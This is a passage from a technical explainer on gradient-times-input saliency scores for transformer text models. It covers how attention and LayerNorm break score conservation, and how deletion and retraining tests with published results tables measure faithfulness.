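| Fall in logit if the token leaves the text | 1.76 | −0.24 | |

The dot product for the second token is positive, although the token's value is negative. Shrinking its embedding to zero would remove the negative value but also raise its attention score from −1 to 0, which would take attention away from the first token. On balance, the logit would fall slightly, consistent with the positive dot product. Deleting the token instead would give the first token all the attention and raise the logit to 1. So the token counts slightly in favour of the label when the baseline is a zero embedding, but against it when the baseline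 is the text without that token.

Lopardo and colleagues also derived a formula for LIME, which replaces words with an "unknown" token. In long documents with no repeated words, a word's LIME score is about 1.5 times the difference between its α*u* and the α*u* of the "unknown" token in the same position. LIME and gradient-times-input therefore share a leading term but use different baselines.

The theorem covers one attention layer, without residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) or further nonlinear layers. The proof treats the query as fixed, which is correct for the words of the text but leaves out part of the gradient at the marker. In a deeper model, earlier layers mix the tokens before they reach the last attention layer, so the gradient at a word's embedding need not be proportional to any single attention weight. The paper's experiment with a six-layer classifier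 compared attention weights only with LIME. The theorem's model also has no LayerNorm, which matters more for the dot product than attention does.

### How attention and LayerNorm break conservation

In the toy model, the two dot products add up to 1.18, but the logit is 0.76. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced such discrepancies to two components of the transformer by comparing the total gradient-times-input at each component's inputs with the total at its outputs.

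For an attention head, the result follows from enlarging all the embeddings by 1%. The values grow by 1%, and on their own they would raise the head's output by 1%, as conservation requires. But an attention score is the product of a key and a query, both of which grow, so the scores grow by about 2%. This makes the softmax favour high-scoring tokens more strongly. The resulting change in the average value is proportional to the covariance between scores and values, which measures whether tokens with above-average scores also have above-average values. In the one-dimensional case where the head's output is the logit,

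sum of input scores = logit + 2 × covariance.

The covariance in the toy model is 0.42, and it counts twice. It first accounts for the difference between 0.76 and 1.18. It is also the score of the embedding that supplied the query, which the table leaves out and which raises the total to 1.60. Ali and colleagues state their proposition for centred attention scores and embeddings, but the steps of their proof give the same covariance term without that assumption. Since the attention scores depend on the embeddings, the covariance will rarely be zero, and some heads get too much or too little of the total.

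LayerNorm has a more drastic effect. Its divisor is √(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the vector's numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the vector grows by 1%, the deviations from the mean grow by 1%, but so does the divisor, apart from ε. The output therefore hardly changes. The exact result is

sum of input scores = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) × sum of output scores.

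The factor equals ε / (ε + Var). If ε is 10⁻¹² and the variance is 0.001, the factor is about one billionth, so almost none of the total score gets through the layer.

Ali and colleagues repair both components by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisors as constants, fixed at their values from the forward pass on this text. An attention head then computes a weighted average with fixed weights, and LayerNorm only subtracts a mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Both operations are linear, so gradient-times-input conserves the total. The repair requires one instruction per component to block the gradient, followed by ordinary gradient-times-input. The repaired method took 0.012 seconds per SST-2 sentence, compared with 0.017 for the unrepaired method, because the backward pass has less to compute.

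On an SST-2 classifier and a digit classifier, the sum of the repaired scores was much closer to the output than the sum of the unrepaired scores. The remaining differences probably came from biases. For the digit classifier, the unrepaired sums were almost anticorrelated with the output. The repaired scores also did better in the paper's perturbation tests on text.

Conservation alone doesn't show that the repaired scores are faithful, because dividing the logit equally among all tokens also conserves it. The repair also gives too little credit to any word that matters mainly because it directs attention to other words. In the toy model, the query's embedding gets a score of zero, even though changing it from 1 to −1 would reverse the sign of the logit. The repaired scores describe a linear function that matches the model's output on this text. Whether that function is a better guide to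 the model than the gradient depends on how the model uses attention.

### What LayerNorm does to scores in BERT

Ali and colleagues describe LayerNorm's mean and variance as taken over the activations of a channel, and their formulas for the repair average over the tokens of the text. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) instead defines a separate mean and variance for each position, computed over the numbers in that position's vector. Transformers such as BERT use this version. The equation for the total has the same form in both cases, but with separate statistics it applies to each token, so each token's score collapses as well as the sum of the scores.

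The proposition of Ali and colleagues, combined with two properties of LayerNorm, has a consequence for BERT. For each token, BERT adds three vectors, which represent the word, its position and the segment of text it belongs to. It applies LayerNorm to the sum and passes only the result to the first block, so everything the model computes about a token depends on the normalized vector.

The vector (6, 5, 1) can stand in for the sum. Its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2.16, so LayerNorm turns it into (0.926, 0.463, −1.389). Doubling the vector to (12, 10, 2) or adding 1 to each number to get (7, 6, 2) gives the same result. Ba and colleagues prove this invariance to scaling for LayerNorm in general. If the rest of the model just outputs the first normalized number, 0.926, the gradient with respect to the original vector is (0.176, −0.220, 0.044).

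Stretching the vector doesn't change the output, so the gradient has no component along the vector, and the dot product is 1.058 − 1.102 + 0.044 = 0. Setting the vector to zero would lower the output from 0.926 to 0, so the estimate misses the entire effect. Shifting all three numbers equally doesn't change the output either, so the gradient's entries add up to zero and the signed gradient mean is also zero. Both results hold for every token in every text, whatever the later layers compute. DistilBERT normalizes its embeddings in the same way, so the eight dot products for "I hate this so much!" would add up to about zero instead of the "negative" logit of 4.17.

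In practice, the software will print small numbers rather than exact zeros. These are probably mostly rounding error, because 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits and the true value may be a billion times smaller than the terms that cancel. A heat-map that scales its colours to the largest score would make this noise look like a pattern.

The norms don't collapse. In the example, the gradient's L2 norm is 0.286 and the product norm is 1.53. But each is partly arbitrary. Doubling the vector halves the gradient and its norm, although the model's output stays the same. Doubling doesn't change the product norm, but shifting the vector to (7, 6, 2) raises it to 1.81, again without changing the output.

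Ali and colleagues propose holding the divisor constant, which changes the gradient to (0.309, −0.154, −0.154). The dot product of this gradient with the vector is 0.926, exactly the output. The gradient's entries still add up to zero, however, so the change doesn't stop the signed gradient mean from being zero.

The dot product of gradient and input is zero when the software uses the sum of the word, position and segment vectors before LayerNorm. The derivation of this result doesn't apply to the vector after LayerNorm, where the dot product can be informative. If the software takes the gradient before LayerNorm but multiplies it by the word's embedding alone, the score needn't be zero either. But because the dot product for the whole sum is zero, the word's score must be equal and opposite to the combined score of its position and segment vectors, so a high score for the word could equally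 be read as a low score for those vectors. Tests on BERT with planted words agree with the derivation.

### Integrated gradients behind LayerNorm

Integrated gradients is meant to avoid the problems of a gradient taken at a single point. But with a zero baseline, its path changes only the scale of the embeddings, and BERT's LayerNorm undoes this scaling. The model's output is almost the same when the embeddings are scaled to 10% as when they are at full size, and the gradient at 10% is about ten times the gradient at the real input.

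The average gradient is therefore the ordinary gradient multiplied by the same number for every token, about 5.2 with 100 equally spaced points that end at the real input. If ε and rounding are negligible, integrated gradients ranks the tokens in the same order as gradient-times-input but takes 100 times as much computation.

This applies to the usual approximation, not to the exact integral. The exact scores must add up to the difference between the outputs at the real input and at the baseline. The output barely changes along most of the path, so nearly all of that difference arises very close to zero, where ε is no longer negligible. With ε at 10⁻¹² and a variance of 0.001, this happens when the embeddings are at about 0.003% of their real size. The first of 1,000 equally spaced points is at 0.1%, so the approximation misses most of the change. If the software also takes the gradient at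 the baseline, it divides by √ε, or one millionth, and the resulting gradient can outweigh all the others.

A user can detect the problem by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the two outputs. Using more points near zero would bring these two numbers closer, but the scores would then describe how BERT responds to embeddings tens of thousands of times smaller than any it saw in training. A baseline made of real tokens, such as the mask token, avoids this particular problem because the path to it changes the direction of the embeddings as well as their length.

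### Models in which the embedding bypasses LayerNorm

The derivation requires every path from the embedding to the output to pass through a LayerNorm that acts on the embedding alone. BERT meets this condition because it normalizes the summed embeddings before the first residual connection. GPT-2 and many later language models don't meet it because they normalize only the input to attention, while the residual connection carries the original vector past the block and adds the block's output to it.

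Suppose a block adds (0, 0, 1) to the embedding (6, 5, 1). The sum is (6, 5, 2), and a later LayerNorm turns its first number into 0.98. If the embedding doubles, the block still adds (0, 0, 1), because its input is normalized. But the sum is now (12, 10, 3), and LayerNorm turns its first number into 0.95. The embedding's length relative to what the block adds therefore affects the later normalized values, so the dot product of the gradient and the embedding needn't be zero.

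The signed gradient mean remains zero in GPT-2 because the residual connections carry any equal shift in all the vector's numbers to the final LayerNorm, which removes it. LLaMA models use RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the vector's root mean square without subtracting the mean, so even the signed mean can be nonzero.

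## Deletion tests on trained classifiers

Gradient-times-input provably equals the effect of removing a token under certain conditions, but trained classifiers rarely meet them. Researchers therefore also measure the effect directly by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and running the classifier again. If the classifier relied on those tokens, its confidence in the label should fall.

### The procedure

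1. Score every token in a text and rank the tokens from highest to lowest.
2. Delete the top share of the ranking, such as 10% of the tokens, or replace those tokens with a mask token or a vector of zeros.
3. Run the classifier on the altered text and record how its output changed.
4. Repeat with larger shares, keeping the original ranking.
5. Average the changes over the shares and over many texts.
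6. Run the same test with random rankings and compare the results.

The test needs no human annotations, and once the saliency scores are computed it uses only the classifier's outputs, so it can compare very different saliency methods on one model. But it assumes that tokens contribute more or less independently, and the altered texts may be unlike any in the classifier's training data, so some results are ambiguous.

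### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that later papers often use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the top-scored tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

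sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone).

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the tokens. Low sufficiency means that the tokens alone are enough for the prediction, so a lower score is better despite the name.

Suppose a classifier gives "a slow but wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One saliency method ranks "wonderful" first and "but" second, while another ranks "slow" first and "wonderful" second. The probabilities below are invented.

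| Selected tokens | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| wonderful, but | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| slow | 0.97 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| slow, wonderful | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The first method does better on both measures. But "slow" does affect the classifier. It counts against the label, so deleting it raises the label's probability. A gradient norm could rank "slow" first because of this effect, which would lower its comprehensiveness score. Other things being equal, a signed score should therefore have an advantage over an unsigned one in this test.

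The results depend on how many tokens the experimenter deletes. DeYoung and colleagues first set the number to the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset. They also averaged the results of deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), because it corresponds to the area between the classifier's original output and the curve of its output as tokens are deleted.

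ERASER's formula includes a deletion share of zero, for which comprehensiveness is always zero. In the example, averaging over zero, one and two deleted tokens gives the first method (0 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.43 and the second (0 − 0.07 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.09. With five shares plus the zero, even a ranking whose first deletion took the probability from 1 to 0 and kept it there would score only 5/6, or 0.83. For short texts, the result also depends on how the software rounds. The inputs in e-SNLI, one of the seven datasets, average 16 tokens in ERASER's count, and both 1% and 5% of an input of that length are less than one token.

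The random rankings in the last step provide a baseline for these numbers. When DeYoung and colleagues assigned random scores, sufficiency was 0.487 on e-SNLI but 0.122 on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against source texts. A sufficiency of 0.3 would therefore be better than chance on e-SNLI but worse on FEVER.

### Other versions of the test

Some studies count how many tokens they have to delete, in order of score, before the predicted label changes. DeYoung and colleagues credit this measure to Serrano and Smith (2019). In the example, deleting "wonderful" changes the label, so the first method needs 20% of the tokens. If deleting "slow", "wonderful" and "but" leaves a probability of 0.48, the second method needs 60%. The measure is easy to interpret, but it doesn't reflect losses of confidence too small to change the label, and the classifier has to be run again after every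 deletion.

Ali and colleagues, who proposed holding LayerNorm's divisors constant, used an activation test and a pruning test. The activation test starts with an empty text and adds tokens, highest-ranked first, and the predicted class's output should rise quickly. The pruning test starts with the full text and removes tokens, lowest-ranked first, and the output should stay close to its original value for as long as possible. At every stage of both tests, as with sufficiency, the classifier receives only the tokens the method ranked highest.

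Unlike the other measures, pruning counts a change in either direction as an error. The first method might rank "slow" last because the word opposes the label. Pruning "slow" would then raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.97. If the second method ranked "a" last, pruning it might lower the probability only to 0.89. So a ranking by signed contribution can do well on comprehensiveness and badly on pruning, unless the experimenter sorts by absolute value for the pruning test.

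### The dot product and the norms on nine classifiers

Atanasova and colleagues tested the mean of the product, its norm and several other scores on a CNN, an LSTM and the standard small BERT model. The CNN and LSTM used pretrained word vectors. The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (e-SNLI), judging the sentiment of film reviews, and judging the sentiment of tweets.

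They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, and measured the classifier's F1 score on the test set at each step. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They then computed the area under the curve of F1 score against the share of tokens masked. They trained each classifier with five random seeds and averaged the results.

A lower area is better, because performance should drop sharply early on if the top-ranked tokens matter. The paper's formula subtracts the masked performance from the original, which would make higher values better, but its results table treats lower values as better. An area of 37 corresponds to an average F1 of 0.37 over the whole range of masking. If masking the top-ranked 10% of tokens were enough to make BERT predict the same class for every e-SNLI pair, the area would be about 20.

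The table gives the areas from the paper's appendix, with each classifier's F1 on unmasked text. Occlusion used zero as its baseline.

| Classifier and task | F1 | Gradient L2 norm | Product norm | Mean of the product | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.892 | 38.01 | 37.05 | 56.98 | 55.24 | 56.05 |
| BERT, reviews | 0.856 | 49.05 | 50.22 | 64.47 | 69.00 | 49.26 |
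| BERT, tweets | 0.781 | 39.29 | 37.04 | 55.52 | 52.23 | 56.45 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.768 | 34.16 | 31.55 | 47.06 | 54.32 | 56.05 |
| CNN, reviews | 0.773 | 49.04 | 49.20 | 62.05 | 59.86 | 49.26 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.730 | 35.67 | 35.86 | 64.45 | 61.17 | 56.45 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.793 | 38.26 | 37.95 | 49.52 | 54.73 | 56.05 |
| LSTM, reviews | 0.567 | 36.22 | 36.03 | 43.57 | 45.01 | 49.26 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.727 | 37.23 | 36.75 | 48.71 | 48.68 | 56.45 |

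Both norms beat the mean of the product in all nine rows, and so also beat the dot product, which ranks tokens in the same order as the mean. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations perform best, but their results support the norms rather than the classic signed gradient-times-input score. For BERT, the signed score was no better than a random ranking on e-SNLI and tweets, and worse than random on reviews.

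Multiplying the gradient by the embedding made little difference to the norms. The gradient norm and the product norm are within three points of each other in every row.

LayerNorm might explain part of the dot product's failure on BERT, if the software took the embeddings before LayerNorm and the scores were mostly rounding error. The CNN and the LSTM have no LayerNorm, and the mean of the product beat random for both on e-SNLI. But rounding error can't explain all of it. On e-SNLI, BERT's dot-product scores agreed with human annotations slightly better than random scores did (0.356 against 0.297), which pure noise would not do. And the CNN's dot products did worse than random on tweets, even though the CNN has no LayerNorm.

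Occlusion's results are harder to explain. Occlusion measures almost the same thing as the first steps of the test, so it ought to do well, yet it was close to random for BERT on e-SNLI and 20 points worse than random on reviews. Averaging over embedding dimensions can't explain this, because occlusion has no gradients to average. Redundant words all get occlusion scores near zero, which could make a ranking uninformative, but a ranking that is worse than random must put dispensable tokens near the top. Occlusion gives signed scores, as the dot product does and the norms do not, so an error in how the study handled signs could also produce this pattern. Until someone replicates the result, the dot product's nine losses out of nine are weaker evidence against it than they appear.

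### What the random ranking shows about film reviews

On film reviews, neither norm clearly beat the random baseline for BERT or the CNN. The reviews were long, and the test set contained only 199 of them. BERT's areas for the two norms also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of about 9 points. The test may have been too noisy to detect a modest advantage, but it provides no evidence that any gradient score was faithful on this task.

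The gradient scores' advantage over random masking on the LSTM was probably smaller than the table implies, with areas of about 36 against 49 for random. The paper has only one random result per task, which it uses for all three kinds of classifier. The LSTM's F1 on reviews was just 0.567 before any masking, so if its average F1 under random masking were 0.49, masking words at random would have hardly affected it. Its own random result was probably lower.

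Unmasked performance also affects comparisons between architectures. Atanasova and colleagues found that the CNN had the best faithfulness results for seven of nine methods on e-SNLI, and suggested that its simpler structure makes it easier to explain. But the CNN started with an F1 of 0.768, compared with BERT's 0.892, so its curve could not fall as far. For the product norm, the area is 41% of the unmasked F1 for the CNN and 42% for BERT, so by this measure the score worked about equally well on both.

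### Faithfulness and the overall averages

The paper's main results table averages measures of five properties, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, so it does not show faithfulness separately. One property is faithfulness, measured by masking. The others are agreement with human annotations, how well the saliency scores predict the classifier's confidence, and whether the scores are similar when internal activations are similar, both across differently trained classifiers and across texts, which count as two properties.

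For BERT on e-SNLI, these overall averages are 0.796 for the product norm, 0.364 for the mean of the product and 0.201 for random scores. They resemble the faithfulness results here, but the two can differ greatly. LIME had the highest overall average for BERT on e-SNLI, 0.809, although its area in the masking test was 48.14, compared with 37.05 for the product norm. On film reviews, the masking test could not distinguish BERT's product norm from a random ranking, yet the product norm's overall average was 0.676, compared with 0.517 for random scores. Someone reading only the averages would conclude that the product norm was informative about the classifier.

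Including human agreement in such an average is a particular problem because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues found that high faithfulness and high human agreement did not necessarily go together. On film reviews, BERT's gradient norm agreed with human annotations more than twice as well as random scores did (0.188 against 0.079), yet its masking result was the same as random. For the CNN on the same reviews, the mean of the product agreed with people slightly better than the product norm did (0.121 against 0.113), but its masking result was 13 points worse.

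### Text generation in 2026

Recent deletion tests of gradient-times-input have mostly moved from classifiers to language models that generate text. These tests remove tokens from the prompt and measure how far the probability of a particular continuation falls.

In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-times-input with LIME, occlusion, two other methods and their own new score. They used six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and prompted them with four unfinished passages and three questions. For each prompt and model, they fixed the model's response and measured how altering the prompt changed that response's log-probability.

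They computed comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a normalized AOPC and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the saliency scores are used to predict how random changes to the input change the output. It therefore depends on the size and sign of the scores, whereas the deletion measures depend only on their order.

Shilpika and colleagues report that their own score was better than the others or close to them in most cases. The score is the log-probability of the response given the full prompt, minus its log-probability when the token could be any word in the vocabulary, with each word weighted by how well it fits the context. Their deletion test also replaced tokens and measured the response's log-probability, so the score estimates nearly the same quantity as the test, and its good result is unsurprising. The score also takes far more computation than a gradient, because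 it requires the model's probabilities for every possible replacement of every token. The comparison used seven prompts and no classification task, so it provides little evidence on whether gradient-times-input is faithful for classifiers. Shilpika and colleagues also describe gradient-times-input as an element-by-element product without specifying whether the final score was a dot product or a norm.

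*Jacobian Scopes* has a much larger test, with 1,000 passages for each of two tasks. One is LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, a word that people can guess only from clues several sentences earlier. The other is German-to-English translation. The test replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the falls in the correct token's log-probability into an AOPC. The table gives the results with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The first number in each cell is for LAMBADA and the second for translation.

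| Model | Random | Integrated gradients | Product norm | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 / 0.30 | 1.19 / 1.04 | 1.28 / 1.04 | 1.30 / 1.06 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.61 | 1.12 / 0.77 | 1.16 / 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 / 0.25 | 1.71 / 1.36 | 1.72 / 1.35 | 1.68 / 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 / 0.20 | 1.39 / 1.12 | 1.39 / 1.11 | 1.34 / 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 1.56 / 1.36 | 1.64 / 1.30 |
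| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 / 0.18 | 1.50 / 1.34 | 1.70 / 1.17 | 1.78 / 1.06 |

Both norms did at least three times as well as random in every case. Each beat the other in six of the twelve comparisons, with the gradient norm ahead on LLaMA and the product norm ahead on Qwen. As in the 2020 study, multiplying by the embedding made little difference when the score was a norm. Integrated gradients requires more computation but clearly beat the product norm only once, on translation with the larger Gemma model. The comparison leaves out the dot product, even though the zero vectors used in the test match the dot product's baseline.

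Two of the paper's new scores did better still. They are also gradient norms, but they ignore which token is correct. The Fisher Scope measures sensitivity in the direction that most changes the model's whole distribution over next tokens, and the Temperature Scope measures how sensitive the model's overall confidence is. The better of the two significantly beat the best of the other methods in 10 of 12 cases, even though the test tracks only the correct token's probability. *Jacobian Scopes* suggests that likely predictions depend most on the tokens that move the whole distribution. Alternatively, removing such tokens may disrupt the model's processing in general, which would lower the correct token's probability whether or not they were evidence for it.

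### Recent tests on classification

In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) tested classification with larger models but did not include gradient-times-input. They trained three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify sentiment and hate speech, replaced the top-scored tokens with spaces and measured the fall in accuracy. On hateful posts, replacing the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points for the Llama model, 57 for the Qwen model and 35 for the Mistral model. Using the paper's own method, which ranks tokens by patterns in the model's hidden states, lowered it by 44 to 46 points for all three. The published comparison has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen if tokens had been replaced at random.

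*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests gradient-times-input and other methods on BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder of the same kind. On one artificial dataset, the classifiers failed to learn the task, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for all the methods. Sufficiency was near zero because the classifiers were guessing, and were about as confident with one token as with the full text. Normally, a sufficiency of zero would indicate that a method had found all the evidence the classifier needed. The plain gradient had a strong bias towards certain tokens and positions on this dataset, and neither measure revealed it.

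## Whether deletion tests measure faithfulness

A deletion test removes words from a text and runs the classifier on what remains. Most classifiers were not trained on such incomplete texts, so the output may change because the text is damaged rather than because a particular word is missing.

In *Faithful to Whom?*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give an example from an SST-2 sentiment classifier. They ranked the tokens of a phrase by integrated gradients and replaced them one at a time with the token for unknown words, shown here as a blank.

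| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The ___ images and solemn words | 97.6% |
| The ___ ___ and solemn words | 96.4% |
| The ___ ___ and ___ words | 71.7% |
| ___ ___ ___ and ___ words | 86.0% |
| ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ words | 94.8% |

After three replacements the probability is 0.27 below its original value, so the ranking looks fairly good. After five it is only 0.04 below. The classifier assigns a probability close to 1 that five blanks followed by "words" are a positive review, although the text no longer contains any opinion.

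Crothers and colleagues also compared the network's internal vectors for masked and unmasked texts. The SST-2 phrases in their sample averaged 12 tokens, and masking two tokens moved the vectors well away from those of ordinary phrases. Two masks had less effect on the vectors of longer texts, but changing a longer text's label usually took many more masks.

### Confident answers to nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) scored words by the dot product of gradient and embedding, deleted the lowest-scoring word, and repeated this for as long as the model gave the same answer. They tried several orders of deletion in parallel to find the shortest input that kept the answer. Of their three LSTM-based models, one answered questions about a passage, one classified sentence pairs from SNLI (the dataset behind e-SNLI), and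 one answered questions about images.

The remnants averaged 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 words for the second sentence of an SNLI pair. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is therefore −0.13, which would count as an excellent result. People did much worse with the remnants. Their F1 score on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first fell from 76% to 28%.

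Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because models aren't ordinarily trained to be unsure about meaningless input. Another possible explanation for SNLI is that its second sentences contain such strong cues to the label that a classifier can learn the task without the first sentence. When Feng and colleagues ran 150 of the shortened pairs through a second model with a different architecture, it gave the same label 81.3% of the time. Quirks in one network's weights would be unlikely to produce that much agreement, but both models may have learned the same cues. If so, the remaining words were implausible but faithful, and people's failure to understand them is not evidence against the scores.

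In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest dot product, although without it nobody could tell which team the question was about. Deleting it left the model's confidence at about 0.9, so the low score was correct about the model. Feng and colleagues likewise attribute the fault to the model.

Their results do count against any test that ranks the words once and keeps the ranking. In one question, they measured the effect of deleting each word in turn and found that "advertisement" was the most important. After they deleted one unimportant word, "advertisement" became the least important.

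They then trained the models further to be uncertain about the remnants. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but the average remnant of a question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. A deletion test therefore measures how a model behaves on damaged text, which can differ greatly even between models that behave almost identically on normal text.

### Where the output for a damaged text comes from

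Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject a common version of the objection, the doubt about whether confidence fell because the text lost information or because it became strange. For a single trained model the cause is clear, because the experimenter replaced some tokens and the output changed.

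Hase and colleagues object that readers expect a saliency score to reflect what the model learned from its data. The training data barely constrain the model's output on inputs unlike any in the training set, so that output depends heavily on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and the training settings. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT classifier trained to label the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token. Each word's comprehensiveness is then the model's probability for that word minus its probability for the mask token, and no training example directly influenced the second probability.

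How strange the text becomes depends on how the experimenter removes the tokens. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with an improved training recipe) on SNLI and SST-2, with ten random seeds each. They removed random tokens in five ways and compared how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed tokens. Replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did. This is a problem for gradient-times-input, because the test that matches its zero baseline is also one of the most disruptive. *Jacobian Scopes* also used zero vectors in its tests of large language models.

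Another of the five ways was to fill the gaps with words proposed by a language model and average the classifier's predictions over the proposals. Its accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best alternative, even though the filled-in texts should look the most natural. But the comparison was uneven, because Hase and colleagues used only one random deletion per text here and took the majority prediction over ten for the other ways. The proposed words can also give the classifier false evidence. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the filled-in texts were unfamiliar to the classifier.

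### Retraining after each deletion

One solution is to retrain the classifier on texts with words deleted, so that these texts no longer differ from its training data. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for images in 2019 and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They removed the top-scored features from the whole dataset, trained a new model on what remained, and compared it with a model trained after random removal. If the scores are faithful, the first model should do worse.

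*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts the test to text and tries to fix a flaw in it. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a classifier might rely only on "great", and a faithful method would then rank "great" first. But a classifier retrained without "great" can use "liked" instead, so it still performs well and the method looks unfaithful. The paper therefore recomputes the scores after each round of masking and retraining, so that "liked" gets a high score and the next round masks it.

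They tested the change on an artificial dataset in which 4 of 16 features carry the same information and the rest carry none. When they used a linear model's weights as the scores, their recursive test gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, but the original test did not.

They masked text in steps of 10% and reduced each curve to one number, the area between the random curve and the method's curve divided by the area between the random curve and a horizontal line at the performance with everything masked. Suppose accuracy is 0.90 on intact texts, 0.80 with a random half of the tokens masked and 0.50 with all of them masked. If masking the top-scored half lowers accuracy to 0.60, the two areas are 0.10 and 0.25, and the result is 40%. Zero means the method does no better than random masking, and a negative number means it does worse.

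Their "input times gradient" is the dot product, because they took gradients with respect to one-hot vectors. Their "gradient" is the L2 norm of the one-hot gradient, which has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, so it differs from the norm of the gradient at the embedding. The table gives percentages averaged over five seeds. Anemia and Diabetes contain medical records of over 2,000 tokens on average, IMDB and SST contain film reviews, and bAbI is a set of artificial question-answering tasks.

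| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: norm | LSTM: dot product | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: norm | RoBERTa: dot product | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
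| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

The dot product did better than random in 13 of the 16 cases, with confidence intervals entirely above zero. This is far better than in the masking tests of Atanasova and colleagues, where BERT's dot products were no better than a random ranking. Retraining and recomputing the scores may explain some of the difference, and so may the choice of vector. RoBERTa normalizes its embeddings as BERT does, but Madsen and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the word's embedding alone, so LayerNorm did not force their scores to zero.

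On RoBERTa, the norm scored higher than the dot product on all eight datasets, though often by less than the uncertainty in the results. On the LSTM, each scored higher on four datasets, and the dot product was far ahead on both sets of film reviews. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient and scored lower than the dot product in 9 of the 16 cases. Attention weights were among the best methods for the LSTM on every dataset except SST. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. The dot product's scores on SNLI, −10.7 for one model and 41.0 for the other, support this conclusion.

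Retraining creates a problem that Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. The scores explain the correct label, so the pattern of masks can reveal that label. For example, the test masks "bad" in a negative review, where its dot product is high, but keeps it in a positive review that says "not bad", where its dot product is negative. The retrained classifier can then learn that an unmasked "bad" means "positive". RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 did rise slightly when 60% of the tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. It should affect signed scores most, because a norm for "bad" could be high in both reviews, and the test would then mask the word in both. Some of the norm's lead on RoBERTa may therefore be an artefact of the test.

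A more serious limitation is that every retrained classifier is a new model. If the original did not use "liked" but the retrained one does, the test measures what this architecture can learn from the remaining words. Madsen and colleagues accept this and present their results as measurements of an architecture on a task. Developers therefore can't use the test to check whether they can trust a deployed classifier's heat-maps. The test also needs a separate training run for every method, masking step and seed, which makes it hard to apply to large language models.

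### Training the model to expect masks

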